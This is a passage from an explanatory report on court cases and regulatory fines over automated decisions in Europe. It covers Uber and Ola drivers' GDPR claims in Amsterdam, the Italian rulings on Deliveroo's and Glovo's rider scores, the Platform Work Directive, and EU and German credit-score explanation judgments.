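In the two data cases, the drivers were collecting evidence to prove in a different dispute that they were employees. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the degree of algorithmic control over their work mattered for this. Ola objected that the requests, and the involvement of the union and Worker Info Exchange, abused data protection rights, but the appeal court rejected that argument. The four deactivated drivers had the more immediate aim of contesting an accusation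 of fraud.

### What the apps decide

Uber's matching system, called batched matching, groups nearby drivers and passengers and looks for the best set of pairs, rather than simply sending each passenger the nearest car. In a hypothetical example, driver A is two minutes from Paula and four from Quentin, while driver B is three minutes from Paula and ten from Quentin. If A goes to Paula and B to Quentin, the passengers wait a total of 12 minutes. If A goes to Quentin and B to Paula, they wait 7. Driver A sees only that a passenger two minutes away went to someone else, and cannot tell whether the reason was the shorter total wait or something in A's own record.

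Uber's upfront pricing system sets the fare before the ride begins, and the app averages the ratings that passengers give each driver. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for drivers (a risk score in the sense used here) and an earnings profile that influenced how it allocated work. Its system also automatically fined drivers by deducting money from their earnings for rides it classified as invalid.

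Uber used software that applied dozens of rules to drivers' behaviour and flagged accounts for suspected fraud. Employees in a risk team reviewed each flag, and two had to agree before Uber closed the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the four drivers each received a message saying that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had allegedly done.

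### The district court's rulings of March 2021

To get an explanation, the drivers had to show that a decision was solely automated and had a significant effect on them. At first instance, they failed to show that matching had such an effect or that deactivation lacked meaningful human involvement.

The Amsterdam District Court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why Uber's matching affected them significantly. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that the court accepted the system had some influence, but not enough to be significant. The court reached the same conclusion about Ola's ride allocation, earnings profile and system for detecting irregularities.

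In the deactivation case, Uber described its risk team's work, and the court found that the drivers had not contested the description. Dutch civil judges treat uncontested statements as proven, so the drivers lost on the facts of a review conducted inside Uber. Those who had never spoken to the team had little basis for contradicting Uber's account.

Ola's deductions were the exception. The court considered them significant because they affected what the driver was owed under the contract, and it found that the system made them without human involvement. Ola had to explain the main assessment criteria and their role in the decision, so that the driver could understand it and check that it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation under the GDPR. They had expected the provision to have no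 effect in practice.

The court also ordered Ola to disclose some data without requiring it to explain how it used them. Ola had to give drivers their anonymised ratings and the personal data behind the fraud probability score and the earnings profile, LatestLaws reported. A driver could then check, for example, whether Ola had recorded the right trips, but would not learn which trips had raised the score. The court refused a request for all personal data because it was too general, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*.

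### The default judgment

A few weeks before these rulings, on 24 February 2021, the same court had reached the opposite conclusion about Uber deactivations in a separate case. It declared that Uber had used solely automated decisions to accuse drivers of fraud, end their contracts and deactivate their accounts, in a judgment whose wording Zwenneblog (2022) reproduces. It ordered Uber to reinstate them within a week and pay costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The claimants were five British drivers and one Dutch driver, according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*.

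This is the only known order in the Uber and Ola litigation to restore drivers' accounts, but it is weak evidence about how Uber worked. Uber had not appeared in court, so nobody disputed the drivers' version of events. The company said that it had only just learned of the case, and that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". A Dutch court generally grants a claim against an absent defendant unless the claim seems unlawful or unfounded. The judges accepted the drivers' version in February and Uber's in March, each time because the other side had not answered it. Neither ruling tested how much the risk team actually did.

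Dutch procedure allows an absent defendant to have the case reopened. It is unclear whether Uber succeeded in reopening it, or whether the six drivers ever returned to the app.

### The appeal judgments of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal decided all three original cases and changed the outcome for most of the systems.

| System | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
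| Uber: account deactivation | Not solely automated; no explanation | Solely automated for three of the four drivers; Uber must explain it to them |
| Uber: matching | No significant effect shown; no explanation | Solely automated with significant effect; Uber must explain how it allocates work |
| Ola: earnings profile | No significant effect shown; Ola discloses the data behind it | Ola must also explain how it uses the profile |
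| Ola: fraud probability score | Ola discloses the data behind it | Ola must also explain how it uses the score |

The court also ordered Uber to explain its upfront pricing. According to the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, the court classed the rating of drivers as an automated decision too. Both companies also had to disclose internal profiles of drivers and the performance tags attached to them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in the data case, Uber had one month from service of the order to comply or face a penalty. Uber had supplied some data as PDFs, and the court held that this did not meet the GDPR's requirement of a machine-readable format for data that people want to take elsewhere.

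The appeal court's reasoning on pricing explains much of the difference from 2021. The court considered the system "taken as a whole" and found that Uber applied it to every passenger, in successive decisions that together determined a driver's income. If a pricing model lowers a driver's pay by 60 cents per ride, the effect of one ride is insignificant, but over 2,500 rides a year the driver loses €1,500. The court's approach is better for systems that manage people continuously, because if judges assessed each ride separately, a company could make thousands of small automated decisions about a person without ever owing an explanation.

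### When is human review more than symbolic?

Uber repeated on appeal that its risk team had investigated every flag. This time the court wanted evidence. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and it identified several gaps:

- Uber did not make clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had.
- It did not explain how they had influenced the decisions.
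- Nothing showed that the team, which worked in Kraków, had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side.
- It gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account for good.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

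An interview is imperfect evidence of human review. An employee can listen to a driver and then follow the software anyway, and a careful employee might clear a driver from the trip records without calling anyone. But a driver knows whether an interview took place and can contradict a company that invents one. Uber relied on its internal protocols, which show only what staff were supposed to do.

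Figures on how often the team cleared drivers flagged by the software would have helped Uber more. If the team had cleared 300 of every 1,000 flagged drivers, a judge could see that a flag did not decide the outcome. If it had cleared two, either the software was almost always right or the staff were approving whatever it produced, and the judge would have to read a sample of files to find out which. Uber presumably had such records, and the court's approach gives companies in a similar position a reason to submit them.

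The court applied this demanding test and also read the right to an explanation narrowly, holding that people are entitled to information about the logic behind a decision only if it was solely automated. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises this reading, which the court based partly on the English and French versions of the GDPR. The paper argues that those versions also allow a broader reading, and points out that the Austrian data protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

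Software also flagged the fourth driver, but because an employee then interviewed the driver, the court did not require Uber to explain the flag. Uber had told this driver what the accusation was. Under this reading, though, another driver might be interviewed without learning what had aroused suspicion, and would have no right to find out. The broader reading would fit the purpose of the right better, because a person needs to know why the software picked them out even if a human made the final decision.

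### What the companies had to explain

The Amsterdam court required Uber to state which factors it had taken into account and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Legal scholars had disagreed about how much the GDPR requires, and the court required more than Wachter and colleagues had thought necessary. As Metikoš recounts, they had argued in 2017 that a controller need only explain in general terms, before any decision, how its system works, and need not give reasons for a particular result.

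The word "aggregate" leaves some doubt, because a driver might learn that cancelled rides generally count for more than detours, but not which of the two led to their own flag. The second requirement should prevent this, because it concerns the reasons for the decision itself. The Court of Justice has since set an EU-wide standard, discussed in the section on credit scores.

Both companies raised the trade-secret defence and argued that drivers who knew how the fraud checks worked could evade them. According to BDK Advokati, the court noted that the exception Uber relied on limits only the right to a copy of personal data, not the right to information about automated decisions. The court also held that refusing all information was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could have explained part of how their systems worked and kept the rest confidential.

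This second reply rules out a blanket refusal but allows some details to stay secret, without specifying which. That question arose again six months later, in a dispute over whether Uber had obeyed the order.

### The cancellation-fee rule

When a passenger cancels late, an Uber driver can receive a cancellation fee. A dishonest driver could exploit this by accepting rides and making the passengers give up. Uber told one of the three successful drivers that an automated rule had flagged him for this kind of fraud. TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) gives the details. The rule considered three things:

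1. the number of cancelled rides for which he had received a fee
2. the number of rides he had performed
3. the ratio between cancelled and performed rides in a given period

Uber said the driver had collected the fee on a disproportionate number of rides within a short time. The driver objected that this explanation was too brief and unclear, and that he still did not know where Uber set the threshold. The judge found the explanation "clear and, for the time being, sufficient". Uber did not have to reveal the ratio, because drivers could then commit fraud with impunity by staying just below it, which Uber said would be "childishly easy".

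Suppose, using invented numbers, that he performed 40 rides in a week and collected a fee on 12 more that passengers cancelled. His ratio is 12 divided by 40, or 0.30. With this answer, he can compare both counts with his own records, and if he finds only 7 cancellations, he can tell Uber that its data are wrong. He can also explain the cancellations, for example by saying that he was waiting outside a stadium where many passengers never turned up.

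But he cannot check whether Uber applied its own rule correctly. If the rule flags ratios above 0.25, his eleventh cancellation correctly triggered the flag, but if the threshold is 0.35, the software made a mistake. He also cannot argue that the threshold is unreasonably low, because he does not know it.

A counterfactual explanation would have helped the driver but caused a problem for Uber. If Uber had told him that he would have escaped the flag with ten cancellations, it would have revealed the threshold to within a single ride, and he could have passed it on to other drivers. When a simple rule has a secret cut-off, the explanation most useful to an innocent driver is also the most useful to someone trying to cheat.

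Uber could have told the driver how often drivers in his city usually collect the fee, which would have shown him how unusual his week was without revealing the limit. Or a judge could have examined the threshold in a closed inspection and confirmed that he had crossed it. The secrecy is more defensible here than in the SyRI case, because Uber named the factors and withheld one number, whereas the Dutch State withheld the entire model, even from the judges. But the driver had to trust Uber on the point in dispute. No court had yet considered whether he, or either of the other two, had committed fraud.

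### €4,000 a day

Uber gave the other two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, no information about the automated flags. Instead, it told them more about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets.

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the appeal judgment and owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, considered it possible that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business and revenue model. She refused Uber's request to cap the penalties, writing that penalties of this size could be a sufficient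 incentive to comply.

The penalties had not been sufficient so far. At €4,000 a day, €584,000 represents 146 days of noncompliance. Split equally, it would give each of the two drivers €292,000, a very large sum for a driver but a trivial one for Uber. The company takes in €4,000 about every three seconds, based on the 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion reported in IO+'s *Uber fined €825M*. A company that expects an explanation to expose its fraud checks or revenue model might rationally pay €4,000 a day for years, even without a ceiling.

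Uber responded publicly that the case concerned three drivers who had lost their accounts years earlier in very specific circumstances, and that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the reviews. People did review the accounts, but Uber's response did not address the finding that it had failed to explain the automated flags that led to those reviews.

It is unclear whether Uber appealed the October ruling, how much it ended up paying, or whether the two drivers ever received their explanation. The documented result of the deactivation case is that one driver received a few sentences about a cancellation-fee rule and two others were awarded a penalty.

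### The regulator's fine

While these cases were in court, the Dutch data protection authority was handling the French complaint described earlier, which led to three fines. The authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU, according to the CNIL. The third fine, of €824,990,000, concerned automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that this fine is 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover and that only Meta has received a larger one under the GDPR.

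The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud or when a driver's ratings fell too low, and permanently blocked them if the ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions flags for detours and for falsely accepting rides. The authority also held that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

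These decisions differ from those the Court of Appeal examined. The four drivers had permanently lost their accounts for alleged fraud after a review by the risk team, so the judges had to decide whether that review was real. The authority relied on what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention". This makes the fine easier to defend in Uber's pending appeal, because a judge who disagreed with the Court of Appeal about symbolic review could still uphold it. But it also means the fine gives companies little guidance on how much review is enough.

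### Lawsuits and fines compared

| | Drivers' lawsuits | Regulator's third fine |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two years and eight months from a deactivation message of August 2020 to the order of April 2023 | About six years from the complaint of 2020 to the fine of August 2026 |
| People covered | The drivers who sued, 13 at most | 171 complainants, but the findings concern Uber's general practice |
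| Money | €584,000 by October 2023, owed to two drivers | €824,990,000, owed to the State |
| Explanation | Ordered for individual drivers; one received an answer the court accepted | None for individual drivers |
| Change to the system | None ordered | Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB |

The lawsuits were faster than the regulator, even though the drivers lost most of their claims at first instance and the appeal took two more years. The gap is smaller if the regulator's earlier work is counted, since its first fine came eight months after the appeal judgments. Both routes were too slow for someone who had lost their income overnight.

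The regulator had a much wider reach and could impose far larger financial penalties. At €4,000 a day, the penalty payments would take about 565 years to equal the fine. The regulator could also investigate for itself, whereas the district court in 2021 relied on Uber's own description of the risk team. If the judges had been able to investigate, they might have discovered two years earlier how little the review involved.

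The fine is harder to credit with changing Uber's practice, since the incidents under investigation date from 2022 or earlier. The investigation, the lawsuits or the prospect of new rules on platform work may have prompted the change. A fine imposed years later could at most deter Uber from returning to its earlier practice, or persuade other platforms to check their own systems.

For drivers, the court orders and the fine differ mainly in who benefits. Only a court could order Uber to give a particular person reasons, and only the penalty payments went to the people Uber had wronged. The fine compensated none of the 171 complainants, who would have to sue separately, although a final decision against Uber would make their claims easier to prove.

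### From access requests to a collective claim

The right of access may matter most as a way to collect data from many drivers at once. In 2026 a Dutch foundation, WIE International, brought a collective action against Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of everyone who has driven for the company since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania and the United Kingdom. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, the foundation says that Uber unlawfully automates pay and the allocation of rides, and that it had no right to train its algorithms on drivers' personal data.

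The foundation obtained ride records through access requests and gave them to Oxera, an economic consultancy. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 48 per cent of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of the automated system, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data the share was 66.7 per cent and the average loss £5,337. These figures come from the claimant's side, and Uber has an incentive to contest them. Hourly earnings also fall when more drivers join or fewer passengers travel, so the court will have to examine how Oxera separated those causes from the algorithm's effect.

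Still, no driver could have produced such an estimate from their own trips. The drivers in the earlier cases had fought for years over explanations that Uber was reluctant to give, but an individual explanation covers only why the app offered one person a particular fare. Raw data may prove more useful for showing whether drivers as a group earn less than before, because their records can be pooled.

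The foundation asks for much more than the Court of Appeal ordered in 2023. It wants Uber to stop automating these decisions unlawfully, destroy the personal data it used for its pricing and allocation models, including for machine learning, and compensate the drivers. The 2023 judgments help the foundation's case because they classed matching and pricing as solely automated decisions with significant effects. But they required Uber only to explain those systems. The GDPR allows such systems only if an exception in Article 22 applies. Uber could invoke the exception for contracts and argue that nobody can price and assign millions of rides by hand. The foundation maintains that no exception applies.

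## Italy: delivery riders' unions against Deliveroo and Glovo

On 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna (2020) ruled for three Italian unions that had argued under equality law that the booking software of Deliveroo, a food delivery company, put strikers at a disadvantage. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) considers this probably the first European decision on algorithmic discrimination. The unions won although Deliveroo never explained how it calculated its scores. They avoided the difficulty faced by the drivers in Amsterdam, who asked Uber to explain its decisions. Two of those drivers were still waiting for an explanation after they had won.

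### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Riders could book working sessions a week ahead. The calendar opened every Monday at 11:00 for the 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics, at 15:00 for the next 25 per cent and at 17:00 for everyone else. Later groups could book only the sessions that earlier groups had left.

The statistics combined two indices, reliability and participation. A rider's reliability fell if they booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Their participation rose each time they made themselves available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone they had booked.

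Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He estimated that a rider could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

In an invented example, Carla and Dario are both in the first group. Carla misses four sessions to strike, and Dario misses the same four to watch football. Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, so reliability here is assumed to be the share of booked sessions a rider attends.

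| | Carla | Dario |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for absence | Strike | Football |
| Sessions booked | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions missed | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability | 80% | 80% |
| Next booking time | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| Hours left to book | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

If Carla earns €10 an hour, falling from 40 hours to 2 costs her €380 a week, on top of the pay she gave up by striking. She might also take a long time to recover, because the statistics covered the last 14 days a rider had worked, not 14 calendar days. If she gets work only one day a week, the strike could count against her for months.

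The groups were fixed shares of all riders, so a strike that everyone joined would have left the ranking much as it was. Striking hurt a rider's ranking most when colleagues kept working. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work.

Deliveroo replied that a striker could log in and refuse every order. The judge answered that the striker would then have to travel to the workplace, which is incompatible with staying away from work. Riders could also cancel in advance, but that would let Deliveroo replace them and defeat the purpose of the strike. Deliveroo maintained that even a last-minute cancellation did not harm a rider's statistics, but it warned on its own website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice might lower them.

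### Why Deliveroo had to prove its case

The software recorded that Carla and Dario had missed four sessions each, regardless of the reasons. The judge held that treating all absences alike was indirect discrimination, because it put riders who exercised their right to strike at a particular disadvantage. Italian equality law protects "personal beliefs" at work, which the country's Court of Cassation interprets as including union activity. The judge applied the same reasoning to riders who missed a session because they were ill, had a disability or were caring for a sick child.

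Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, classifies the case as direct discrimination instead. This matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

The unions relied on witnesses, Deliveroo's standard contract and its web pages, rather than on statistics, to shift the burden of proof. Deliveroo then had to disprove discrimination or justify the rule, and it did neither. It did not explain how it calculated the statistics, and the judge held this against it because only Deliveroo had the information. To justify the rule, it argued essentially that riders were self-employed, which the judge found too abstract.

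Deliveroo's own witness weakened its case by testifying that the company corrected a rider's statistics after an accident that affected consecutive shifts, or after a technical failure of its system. Deliveroo could therefore take reasons into account, but had chosen not to for strikes or illness.

This largely explains why the unions did better than the Uber drivers had at first instance. In Bologna, gaps in the evidence about the software counted against the company.

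The unions could also sue without naming a victim, so no rider had to risk future work by becoming a claimant. Italian law lets unions act when discrimination affects a group whose members they cannot directly identify, and the judge did not require them to prove that any Deliveroo rider belonged to a union.

### What the Bologna ruling changed

The judge ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and in the platform's "frequently asked questions", and to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The judge also ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 in damages, but awarded nothing to riders who had lost hours.

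The judge did not order Deliveroo to change the booking system because the company had withdrawn it on 2 November 2020, 25 days before the final hearing. Deliveroo asked the judge to close the case for that reason. The judge refused because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the system had been discriminatory, and Deliveroo still denied that it had been. A claim for damages can therefore allow a case to continue after an operator has replaced its software, which is useful for challenging systems that change often.

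It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the withdrawal. *Controvento* (2026), a manual by NIdiL CGIL, one of the claimant unions, gives the same date for Deliveroo's mass termination of its old contracts. Deliveroo was moving riders to new terms agreed with a rival union, UGL, which may have been reason enough to change the booking system. The manual also reports that Deliveroo lost an appeal in December 2023. But it says the appeal court confirmed an order to stop the discrimination, which the 2020 ruling did not contain, so the appeal may have concerned a different decision.

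### The duty to inform unions

In 2022 Italy gave unions a right to information about automated systems that manage or monitor workers. The employer must describe what the systems are for, how they work, which data and main parameters they use, how people can correct their decisions, and how accurate and potentially discriminatory they are. The duty also covers companies that organise the work of formally self-employed people. *Obbligo informativo e sistemi integralmente automatizzati* (Peluso, 2023) explains that unions hold this right independently, so a company cannot refuse them on the grounds that it has already informed its workers.

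In Palermo in December 2022, the same three union federations asked Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, for this information. Foodinho refused, and they sued it for anti-union conduct, which Italian judges handle in an urgent procedure.

Foodinho supplied some information during the case. It said that riders with higher scores could book earlier, and that the score depended on customer feedback, work in high-demand slots, the number of orders and whether riders turned up. It did not say how much each factor counted. It named distance from the restaurant and type of vehicle as factors in allocating orders, but did not say how they interacted. It explained why it used facial recognition, but not how the technology worked or how reliable it was.

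On 20 June 2023 the judge found this incomplete and gave Foodinho 15 days to provide the rest. An amendment in May had limited the duty to "fully" automated systems and excluded trade secrets, but neither limit helped Foodinho. The judge considered a system fully automated if nobody intervened at the final stage, even if people had entered the data. Foodinho had not shown that its trade secrets went beyond source code and mathematical formulas. Peluso reports that the judge added a periodic penalty payment, considering it the only way to make the company comply.

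Unions in Turin brought a similar case. The decree of the Tribunale di Torino (2023) records that the company emailed them a new information notice on the evening before the hearing, then asked the judge to close the case. The judge instead took the email as an admission that the unions were entitled to the information. According to NIdiL CGIL, the court found the company's documents vague and ordered it to supply the information the law required.

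In December 2025 another Palermo judge rejected Foodinho's challenge to the June 2023 order. According to NIdiL CGIL, the judge found that Foodinho had still not disclosed the weight of each parameter, how the parameters interacted or whether some prevailed over others. The judge did not require Foodinho to disclose the mathematical formula. Three years after their request, the unions had a list of factors but could not tell which ones mattered. It is unclear how much Foodinho paid in penalties.

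### The Palermo ruling on Glovo's score

The unions also challenged the score itself. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023), which described the information case as essentially preparatory to this one, ruled on 17 November 2023 that three of the criteria were discriminatory:

- **Contribution**, the number of deliveries in the previous 28 days, disadvantaged riders who could work less because of age, disability or family responsibilities.
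- **High-demand hours**, meaning work around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays, disadvantaged the same riders, as well as Jews who observe the sabbath.
- **No-show**, which penalised riders who missed a booked slot, disadvantaged strikers.

The unions did not identify any actual incident or any rider who had been harmed. Foodinho objected that a court cannot rule on hypothetical discrimination. The judge replied that the law allows collective claims without identifiable victims, so a concrete potential for harm was enough. Foodinho also said that slots rarely filled up, but it had defended the no-show penalty as protecting other riders who wanted those slots, which makes sense only if slots sometimes run out.

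Foodinho did not know its riders' personal circumstances, and the judge held that a company that makes workers compete must not deliberately ignore them. This reasoning is broad because almost any score that rewards output will disadvantage people with less time or strength. Much therefore depends on the employer's justification, and Foodinho offered little. It cited no specific business need and said that the score existed to give riders fair access to slots. A platform would have a better chance of defending its score if it could show, for example, that it cannot meet weekend demand without such an incentive.

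The unions lost their claim about facial recognition. Foodinho allowed riders 8 failed facial recognition attempts in Palermo but 17 in Turin before it stopped them from booking new slots, and the unions called this discrimination by geographical origin. The judge disagreed because riders in different cities do not compete with each other, and because Foodinho had based the limits on how much illegal account-sharing it had found in each city.

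Foodinho had to stop the discrimination and, after hearing the unions, adopt a plan to remove its effects. It also had to publish the judgment and pay the unions €40,000. The judge refused to order an impact assessment of Foodinho's automated systems, finding no legal basis for one. The judge also rejected the unions' request for €500 for each day of delay. The judge thought an automatic penalty too harsh when the company had to reorganise its work and nobody could immediately tell whether it had done enough. That is a fair concern, but the refusal left the unions to bring a new case if the plan was inadequate.

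It is unclear what plan Foodinho adopted. By February 2026, NIdiL CGIL was advising its officials on a "free login" model, in which riders work without bookable slots or a reputational ranking. The union argues that the platform's software still decides who gets which orders, so ending the rankings may have moved the problem to a less visible part of the system.

### Evidence of discriminatory effects

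Equality law allowed the unions to win both cases without seeing the code or the formula, but they knew the criteria. Nobody measured how many hours strikers had lost or how often riders with disabilities had to book late. The judges inferred the likely effect from a known rule. This works for a penalty for missed sessions, but not for a model that computes a score from hundreds of undisclosed variables.

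Claimants would then need evidence of results. If a union surveyed 200 riders and found that 30 of the 40 with caring responsibilities (75 per cent) were in the last booking group, compared with 64 of the other 160 (40 per cent), a judge might be persuaded to presume discrimination. But the platform could object that dissatisfied riders were more likely to answer. It might have no better figures itself, because a company that does not record which riders have a disability cannot easily measure how its software treats them. A union may have to collect all its own evidence, unlike the French claimants, who could rely on an internal study by the benefits fund.

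For months, Prisco recorded in a notebook how Deliveroo assigned orders, along with waiting times, scores and penalties. He also collected screenshots and chats from other riders. NIdiL CGIL credits these records with helping to win the Bologna case. Regulators' findings can also help, as in Turin, where the judge cited the Italian data protection authority's 2021 findings about the company's scoring. A Milan court had upheld those findings but annulled the fine as excessive.

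Disclosure and equality claims therefore support each other. De Petris (2024) considers transparency rights central to effective protection against collective discrimination by algorithms, while Carinci sees discrimination bans as a powerful way to make employers disclose how their algorithms work. The Palermo case is a small example of the second effect. To show that the no-show criterion was unimportant, Foodinho told the court that it made up only 5 per cent of the score, the kind of detail it had withheld from the unions.

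### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, should make such evidence easier to obtain. It strengthens platforms' duties to be transparent about their algorithms and introduces a rebuttable presumption that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work (AteneoWeb, *La disciplina italiana sui riders sotto la lente dei consulenti del lavoro*, 2025).

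Its transparency rules also cover systems that only support human decisions, so they go further than the Italian duty as narrowed in 2023. Workers can ask for an explanation of those decisions too, which would have given one Uber driver the right he lacked to know why the software had flagged him. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

Two other provisions address problems the Italian unions faced. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, including equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. This resembles the assessment that the Palermo judge could not order. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, even if confidential. Representatives may bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

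Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Italy's parliament authorised the government to do so in 2025, but in February 2026 the union manual still described this as a future step. It is unclear how many countries met the deadline. If a government is late, riders generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private platform, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

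## Credit scores: the right to an explanation before EU and German judges

The Italian unions could challenge the riders' scores because they knew which criteria went into them, but a person refused a loan usually knows only the outcome. The score behind the refusal often comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's debts and payments and sells estimates of how likely they are to pay. Two Court of Justice rulings, in December 2023 and February 2025, gave such people a right to an explanation from the bureau itself. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), applied those rulings to SCHUFA, the country's best-known bureau. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but under the court's reasoning it must explain much more than it told the claimants if its scores actually affected their contracts.

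### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. People regularly undergo a credit check just to open a current account or get a mobile phone contract. SCHUFA compares a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past, and calculates the probability that this person will pay.

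When applicants asked about a refusal, the bank used to point to SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA would reply that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. Blasek (2025) describes this pattern, as does Hubrig (2026) in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a critical commentary on the German judgments.

The loop had a legal basis, because the duty to explain applies to solely automated decisions. If calculating a score was only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA had made no decision itself and owed no explanation. The bank had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

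The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused the claimant a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA had told the claimant the score and roughly how it worked, but not which data it had used or how much each counted. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, as quoted in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The court reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe the person no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one.

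The ruling also meant that such scoring is lawful only under certain conditions, as PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023) summarised it the same day. The scoring must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The ruling did not settle how much a bureau has to explain, a question raised by a case from Vienna.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough, according to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

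CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the bureau had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour.

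After that decision became final, CK asked the City of Vienna, the authority responsible for enforcing it, to make the bureau comply. The city refused because it considered the duty fulfilled, although the bureau had supplied no further information since the decision.

CK then sued over the city's refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what exactly the bureau should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

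- the personal data the bureau had processed, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the formula had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as age bands

The expert added that, for CK to check all this, the bureau should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

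The judges had reason to want verification because the information the bureau had given CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet its assessment for the operator treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The bureau had either described a different calculation or described the right one incorrectly. In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. That court waited for its own SCHUFA ruling before proceeding, and answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won.

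### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice read Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The controller must give a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if the calculation is complicated. CK must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used.

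The judgment derives this from the explanation's purpose, which is to let people use their right to contest an automated decision. They can hardly do that before they know why the decision went against them.

Given the same purpose, the court held that a bureau cannot comply just by sending the algorithm or describing every step the computer took, since neither is concise and intelligible. Bureaux therefore don't have to publish their formulas, but they also can't meet their duty by overwhelming an applicant with technical material. The judges in the BOSCO case ordered the Spanish government to release source code because Civio wanted to check a program against the law. CK wanted to know why one operator had turned her down, which the code would have done little to explain.

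The Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently clear, that is, one telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. A national judge may therefore accept a counterfactual explanation but does not have to, and may also accept something else.

The court considered two possible explanations for CK's contradictory scores. If the bureau had never shown her the profile it made for the operator, she could demand it as part of her own data. If the bureau had calculated the two results differently, it had to explain the difference. The word "actually" is important in this judgment because even a clear account of a calculation the bureau did not use would not explain her score.

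CK did not get a right to check the explanation herself by running the formula. A bureau could still describe its method falsely, and a layperson could not tell unless the description did not fit the outcome, as happened here.

### A scorecard with three inputs

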